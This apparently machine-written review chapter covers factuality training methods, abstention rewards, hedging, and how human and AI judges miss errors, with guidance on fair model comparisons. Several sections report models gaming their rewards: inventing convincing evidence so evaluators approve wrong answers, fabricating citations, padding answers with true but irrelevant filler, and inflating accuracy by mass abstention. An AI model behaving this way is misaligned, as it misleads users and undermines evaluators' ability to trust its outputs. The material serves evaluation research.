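On short questions, a model can say less by declining to answer or by giving a vaguer answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a two-way reward that gives −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers.

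GRPO compares the reward for each sampled response with the group's average. If a model samples one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the two-way reward gives both −1. Neither is above average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so training reinforces the abstention. If four samples contain two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average three-way reward is 0.25. The abstention is then below average and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions that it rarely gets right.

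The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives its average results across all four sets when it had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Standard RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
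| GRPO, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward cut the share of wrong answers by 33 percentage points and the share of right answers by only 1 point. The model had become much better at choosing when to answer but had not gained knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 38% to 60%. It declined to answer 84.5% of a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, even with search results.

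The RLHF model gave fewer wrong answers than the SFT model but also fewer right ones. In a parallel experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 also gave fewer wrong answers after RLHF than after SFT (62.5% compared with 78.7%), but about as many right ones. Both results fit the view that SFT on answers a model has not already learned trains it to guess.

Results improved further when the Llama model could read retrieved documents. The three-way reward raised its share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%, so training did help the model make better use of the information it had here. With the two-way reward, the model gave right answers 52.2% of the time but wrong answers 47.7% of the time.

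Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two fixed. The second column below gives the confidence above which guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining, calculated as for Kang and colleagues' rewards. The results are for CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | A guess pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
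| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and about 1 point of right ones. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers, but also 6 points of right ones. The researchers concluded that 0 was the best setting, but that depends on their score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

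### Five factuality methods on one model

Most of these results come from the people who designed the methods. Amatya and colleagues independently tried to reproduce five methods, first in conditions close to the original ones and then on a common benchmark. Two, FLAME and FactAlign, train on answers collected in advance. The other three use reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training: Chen and colleagues' method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO; KnowRL, which rewards correct reasoning and appropriate refusals; and FAITH, which adds to the prompt whether the model probably knows the answer.

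None of the five reproduced completely. FLAME still made biographies more accurate than ordinary SFT and DPO did, but by 2.6 points rather than the 5.6 reported in the original paper. Its answers won 38% of comparisons with the ordinary model's, compared with 51% in the original paper. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100, but when Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with the method, its score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out part of the original training data, and the original paper also found no gain without that data.

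KnowRL's released model shows how much abstention can inflate an accuracy score. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than the published gain, because accuracy was calculated only on the questions it answered.

For the common benchmark, the researchers applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. VeriScore checked 490 biographies from each model. For the last column, an AI model also removed credit for claims that did not address the prompt.

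| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method gave a substantial gain. FAITH had the highest precision because its average biography contained only 0.4 supported claims. FLAME's biographies had 17% fewer false claims than the starting model's, but also 12% fewer true ones, so its precision hardly changed. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant lead on relevance-filtered F1@20, at 0.342 against 0.325.

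On SimpleQA, FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5% as its abstention rate rose from 81.2% to 85.1%. FactGRPO's abstention rate instead fell to 41.4%. It attempted 398 more questions than the starting model but got only 18 more right.

In both cases, the model had already changed during SFT. After FLAME's SFT stage, the model abstained on 86.0% of questions and answered 20.7% of the rest correctly. After FactGRPO's, it abstained on 41.6%. FAITH's SFT stage used short answers from question-answering datasets and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, where it stayed after PPO. Across the four methods with a separate SFT stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points. It changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than 3 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

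Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT sets the format and length of answers, leaving the next stage little room to change what the tests count. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results, where GRPO raised precision on biographies from 36.5% after SFT to 47.1% and the number of true claims from 8.9 to 14.8.

The difference in training may explain this. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over about 3,700 steps. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed. They describe their run as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method. Their result therefore does not refute the published gain, but nobody has yet reproduced that gain independently.

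Each method was trained only once for the common benchmark, so the results do not show how much they would vary with the random seed. The benchmark also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and English prompts. FLAME's SFT examples included answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, although the method is meant to train a model on its own answers. The smaller model may not have known all the facts in Llama 2's answers.

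### Filler and other measurement problems

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are true but do not address the prompt. About two fifths of the long answers contained filler, whichever method produced them. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model wrote that it might have no information about him, then wrote that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named several famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward.

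That model came from a run that accidentally left out the relevance term. A second run with the full reward gave similar results, and answers with more filler still tended to receive higher rewards. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, so it cannot offset a large factual score. Chen and colleagues found that the same term made a clear difference in their longer training, so its value is uncertain.

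For all the models that wrote at length, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. These drops probably overstate the amount of filler. In the audit of 300 claims, two of the researchers independently judged relevance as well as support, without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but so were 45% of the claims it removed.

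The audit also shows how hard it is to judge whether a claim is supported. The two people agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict 84% of the time. Both thought 24 of the 300 "claims" were not claims. In one of the biographies, for example, VeriScore had counted each song title in a list as a supported fact.

Changing the evidence source affected measured precision more than did any training method that still produced long answers. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web searches, the starting model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web searches had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the starting model to above it. FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant, so the conclusion that no method helped depends partly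 on the evidence source.

Other measurement choices also affected the results. Switching to a different AI judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, and FactGRPO's small lead on F1@20 was no longer significant at $K = 23$. Claim extraction was also noisy. Two runs of the extractor on the same answers returned identical lists for fewer than half of them.

A more convincing test would repeat Chen and colleagues' full training with several seeds and have people check a sample of claims for truth and relevance. If the number of false claims fell while the number of relevant true claims held steady or rose, the model would be making better use of the information it stores. If both numbers fell, at least part of the gain in precision would come from saying less.

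### Hedging as a sign of a guess

A model could also keep a specific answer and mark it as doubtful, as in "I think she was born in 1884". The reader would lose no detail, but hedging helps only if models do it mainly when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether they do, using 142 factual questions and five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They did not ask the models to state their confidence, so the test covered only unprompted hedges.

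Each question had a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their answers were wrong 39% of the time for complete questions and 52% of the time for incomplete ones.

Hedging was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The strength of the wording separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%, and would discard 72 correct answers along with 128 wrong ones.

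Missing information made little difference to how the models worded their answers either. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated which subject they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only about 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

The 75.3% figure probably overstates how confident the wrong answers sounded. Sadi and colleagues counted answers with words such as "likely" or "generally" as unhedged, along with plain statements, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used strong words such as "definitely". The instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. All five models were finished, so the experiment cannot show whether SFT or preference optimisation made their hedges so uninformative. Because the hedges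 were uninformative, a rise or fall in hedging between the two stages is poor evidence of a change in accuracy unless someone also checks the answers.

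## Whether side-by-side judges notice false and generic answers

A model's hedges don't reliably indicate its errors, so judges in a side-by-side comparison have to find the errors themselves. An error that judges tend to overlook can persist through preference training and then go unnoticed in an evaluation with similar judges. Invented references are an example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to tell whether an answer that looks well sourced actually is, and that developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

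### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which faults lower people's ratings. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. False statements and changes to information supplied in the request had much smaller effects.

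The raters may not have minded false statements or may not have noticed them. A second experiment suggests that they often didn't notice. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write in different tones, had crowdworkers check the answers for errors, and carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
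|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three tones, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 answers across five tones is only about 60 per tone. Their gap between ordinary and authoritative answers therefore amounts to only two or three answers. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much larger.

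Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers probably had little time for it. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Combining their verdicts may also have hidden errors that some workers noticed. The first experiment used the majority verdict of four people per answer, and the second used a similar method. If each person spots an error 20% of the time, and a two–two split counts as half an error, the combined verdict includes the error only about 10% of the time.

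Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. At the same rated quality, the RLHF-trained Llama-2-Chat was more assertive than a Cohere model. The two models differ in much more than RLHF, so the comparison is only weak evidence that preference optimisation makes models more assertive. If it does, hurried judges will miss more errors in the preference-optimised model's answers than in the SFT model's.

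### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT models with the PPO models trained from them. For a reading task with passages of about 5,000 tokens, SFT taught the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to choose one of two answers to a question and argue for it. PPO then used a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on such arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. In a separate programming task, PPO rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

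Evaluators then judged whether each answer was correct, without knowing which model had written it. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The "wrong answers approved" column covers only questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, SFT to PPO | Wrong answers approved, SFT to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
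| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. Both the SFT and PPO models invented evidence for wrong answers, but evaluators found the PPO model's evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less.

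A later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not check an answer and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The models in training received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

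The critics repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the training with the task-specific reward. The original researchers replied that real judges also work with limited information.

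The rerun weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models more misleading. The results from human evaluators still show that people can approve more wrong answers from a model after it is trained with a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Ordinary preference data may have the same flaw, depending on how well its judges can check facts. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers checked them poorly.

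Judges may also reward vague language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Empty rhetoric and weasel words are close to vagueness, so this is some evidence that preference optimisation can make answers vaguer while satisfaction rises. The evidence is indirect, because an answer that contains weasel words can still give specific details, such as an exact date.

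### How well AI judges detect errors

The accuracy of AI judges depends heavily on the task and the instructions. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote two long factual answers to each prompt, and the researchers added errors to one of them. When asked simply which answer was better, GPT-4o chose the unaltered one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 78% of the time with the longer instructions of the ArenaHard benchmark, which have the judge write its own answer first. People were right 77% of the time when they made a choice, but they called 18% of the pairs ties, so they identified the better answer in about 63% of all judgements.

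AI judges seem to do better when they check one fact at a time. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports accuracies of 92% for facts from short answers and 94% for facts from long ones. These tests differ from Findeis and colleagues' test, but the gap makes sense because a judge comparing two long answers can easily miss a single wrong date.

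The way a judge is tested can make it look better than it is. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. Dropping disputed cases also raises agreement. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), an AI judge agreed almost perfectly with people about accuracy (0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance), but the researchers had first removed cases on which the two human annotators disagreed.

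Accuracy can overstate how well a judge notices false answers when most answers are correct. About 87% of the answers in the dataset for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) were correct, so a judge that approved everything would be about 87% accurate without finding any errors. The paper therefore focuses on how well its reward model finds incorrect sentences and answers. A side-by-side evaluation should likewise report the share of false answers that the judge catches.

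AI judges can also mistake style for accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judges' style scores predicted their overall scores almost perfectly for all four judges tested. This may partly be a halo effect, in which a favorable overall impression of an answer raises all its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared an AI examiner with human experts on a Polish legal exam. The AI gave too much credit for style and length, and occasionally rated fatally flawed answers as close to passing.

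An AI judge may miss the same errors as the model it is judging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge can give high scores to clinical text with errors that GPT models routinely miss. Findeis and colleagues found a possible example in programming. Their ordinary AI judges chose between a correct reference program and a faulty one by GPT-4, and picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. The researchers suspect that judges prefer text that resembles their own.

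Asking judges directly about truth does not always help. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), AI judges asked to classify sentences as factual, fictional or contrary to fact could not do so reliably. There is less evidence on how well judges detect vagueness than on how well they detect factual errors, because benchmarks seldom include pairs of answers that differ only in how specific they are.

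### Judges with more time or better tools

One objection to these experiments is that the people were hurried and the AI judges had no access to evidence. Findeis and colleagues gave their AI judges a version of the SAFE fact-checker, which searches the web for each claim. GPT-4o's accuracy on the long answers rose from 63% to 81% with the simple instructions, but only from 78% to 80% with the ArenaHard instructions. The ArenaHard instructions alone therefore improved accuracy almost as much as the search tool did, at a lower cost.

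Tools do not help with every task. Running code raised accuracy on the programming pairs to about 70%, but on hard mathematics problems the ArenaHard judge without the tool did better than any judge with it. The tool-assisted judge had chosen an unsuitable tool in nine of 30 sampled cases that it got wrong. For example, it checked facts when the better response was the one that refused an unsafe request.

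Hosking and colleagues suggest that human judges be trained and well paid, or that researchers carefully combine the verdicts of several judges. But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment still made mistakes, even though they had practised the task, passed a screening and earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a reading question as for a wrong one. The people who supplied the correct answers to those questions had no time limit. Time and access to evidence therefore seem at least as important as training.

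### Running a fair comparison

Researchers comparing an SFT checkpoint with the DPO model trained from it should choose the prompts before seeing any answers and label each by type, such as biographies of obscure people or requests for advice. Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Comparator* that prompt sets at a large technology company usually range from a few hundred to thousands of prompts. Both models should answer every prompt with the same system instructions, temperature and maximum length. Researchers should keep every answer, because rerunning a model after a bad answer would favour that model.

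Next, they should hide the models' names, including any mention of them in the answers, and randomise which answer comes first. An AI judge should see each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 40% of pairs, and in the rest prefers model A 70% of the time. With one random order per pair, A's expected win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. Randomising keeps the judge's position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still makes the difference between them look smaller. Using both orders would show that the judge's choice changes with the order in 40% of pairs and that it prefers A in 70% of the others.

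Accuracy, specificity and overall preference need separate questions.

| Question | What the judge sees | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does this answer contain a false claim? | One answer, with search results or source documents | Yes, no, cannot tell |
| Which answer gives more definite information about what the user asked? | Both answers, at similar lengths where possible | First, second, equal |
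| Which answer would you rather receive? | Both answers, without a list of errors | First, second, equal |

Researchers could also ask judges which answer is more accurate. *TrustJudge* (2025) provides wording that tells the judge to ignore the order, length and source of the answers. But this question does not reveal whether both answers are false, and an instruction to ignore length may not work. Different people should answer the accuracy and preference questions, because Hosking and colleagues found that people's quality ratings reflected errors more closely if they had just checked for those errors. The preferences of people who had just checked for errors would therefore no longer represent those of ordinary users.

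To assess accuracy, judges need evidence and enough time to use it. When several people check an answer, someone should investigate every reported error, because a majority vote can discard an error that only one person found. The tools that check individual claims can supply the evidence and count the false claims in each answer.

The AI judge should not be the one whose preferences were used to train the model being tested, and ideally should come from another model family. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that three judges from different companies ranked five models in the same order, although their scores differed. The comparison measured general preference, so judges might disagree more about facts.

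Finally, researchers should test the judge on answers they have checked themselves. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), for example, inserts a single error at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. People should also check a sample of real answers from each model, including some that the judge approved, since any errors it missed will be in the approved answers.

### Controlling for length and style

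A judge's preference for long answers can decide a comparison even when the models' names are hidden and each pair of answers is shown in both orders. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses an AI judge to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared those answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons, and the detailed answers won 64.3%.

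Their correction estimates how much of each preference is due to length. For a model $m$ and baseline $b$, the chance that $m$ wins on prompt $x$ is

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the overall difference in strength between the two models, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length influences the judge, and the last term accounts for prompts that suit one model better. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

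Suppose two models are equally strong, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the DPO model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, which gives the DPO model a 65% chance of winning. If the length term were zero, its chance would be 50%.

The correction narrowed the range of win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models that had gone through RLHF. Length still affects the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters. In Dubois and colleagues' test, this raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a safeguard they added reduced it to 12.2%.

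Chatbot Arena uses a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's rankings: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each feature enters as a relative difference, such as

$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the other features. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone.

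Length control can remove real differences in quality. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also have better content, which the regression cannot separate from length. In the earlier example, one biography of Oelrich had 8 true claims out of 10 and the other had 15 out of 20. If judges prefer the longer one for its seven extra facts, the regression may count that preference as length bias. The correction can also hide harm, because a user who receives the longer biography still sees its three additional false claims.

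Both results are therefore worth reporting. The uncorrected comparison describes the answers users would receive, and the corrected one estimates the result if the answers were equally long. That estimate is unreliable if one model's answers are almost always longer, because there are few pairs of similar length. Asking both models for answers of the same length would provide better evidence. Researchers should also be careful about which features they treat as style, because correcting for the number of hedges, for example, could remove the vagueness they want to measure.

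### Finding differences nobody predicted

Fixed questions can miss a difference that nobody expected, such as a stock opening in most of one model's answers. LLM Comparator, a tool from Google, helps researchers look for such patterns. An AI judge scores each pair of answers and explains its choice. The tool then groups similar explanations and counts how often each group favours each model. If "is more concise" mostly appears when model B wins, B may write shorter answers.

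The tool also lists phrases of up to seven words that are much more common in one model's answers. In one illustration, "Here's an example" appears 150 times in one set and three times in the other. Researchers can also write their own tests, such as one for bulleted lists. The judge's biases affect these searches less than they affect its explanations, which may not reflect the real reasons for its choices. One participant in Kahng and colleagues' user study checked the judge by hiding its scores, reading the answers, and predicting the scores.

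*VibeCheck* (2024) automates more of the search. It proposes traits, or "vibes", that might distinguish the models, based on small batches of paired answers. By default, it runs three rounds, each with 20 examples in batches of five. It then tests the best ten traits on prompts it has not used before. The tests measure whether judges agree about which answer shows a trait, whether the trait reveals which model wrote an answer, and whether it predicts which answer people prefer. A harmless phrase that one model uses often, for example, might reveal which model wrote an answer without predicting which answer people prefer.

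Fresh prompts are necessary because a large search will find differences due to chance. Among 1,000 phrases that two models use equally often, up to about 50 would appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers could explore one set of 200 prompts, write down a few specific predictions and then test them on 200 new prompts. One prediction might be that the DPO model uses "best known for" in more of its biographies. They should count the answers that contain the phrase, not its total uses, so that one repetitive answer cannot produce the result.

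### A worked test on 200 prompts

Suppose careful judges check both models' answers to 200 prompts. Only model A makes a factual error on 30 prompts, and only model B does on 14. On the other 156, either both make an error or neither does. The table assumes that both make an error on 40 of these.

| | B makes an error | B makes no error |
|---|---|---|
| A makes an error | 40 | 30 |
| A makes no error | 14 | 116 |

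Model A makes errors on 70 of the 200 prompts (35%) and model B on 54 (27%). The difference of 8 percentage points comes entirely from the prompts on which only one model errs. Only A errs on 30 prompts and only B on 14, and (30 − 14)/200 is 8%. The remaining prompts don't affect the difference because both models err or neither does.

McNemar's exact test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if the models were equally prone to error. In that case, each of the 44 disagreements would be equally likely to go against either model, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14, in either direction, is

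$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{14} \binom{44}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{44} \approx 0.023$$

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is fairly good evidence that model A makes errors on more prompts of this kind. If accuracy were one of three differences being tested, a common correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the result would no longer fall below it.

Adding 1,000 easy prompts that both models answer correctly would leave $p$ at 0.023 but shrink the difference from 8 points to 1.3. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference along with $p$. For the original 200 prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.6 to 14.4 percentage points. A test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a $p$ of about 0.08, because it does not account for both models facing the same hard and easy prompts.

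A few mistaken verdicts could change the result. If two of the 30 prompts counted against A should have counted against B, the split would be 28 to 16 and $p$ would be 0.096. Judges can also create a false difference by missing more errors in one model's answers than in the other's. Suppose both models make errors on 60 prompts, but judges catch half of the SFT model's errors and only 30% of the more assertive DPO model's. They would record 30 errors for the SFT model and 18 for the DPO model, and adding prompts would make this false difference look more certain. If a separate check of each model's answers showed those detection rates, dividing 30 by 0.5 and 18 by 0.3 would give 60 errors for both.
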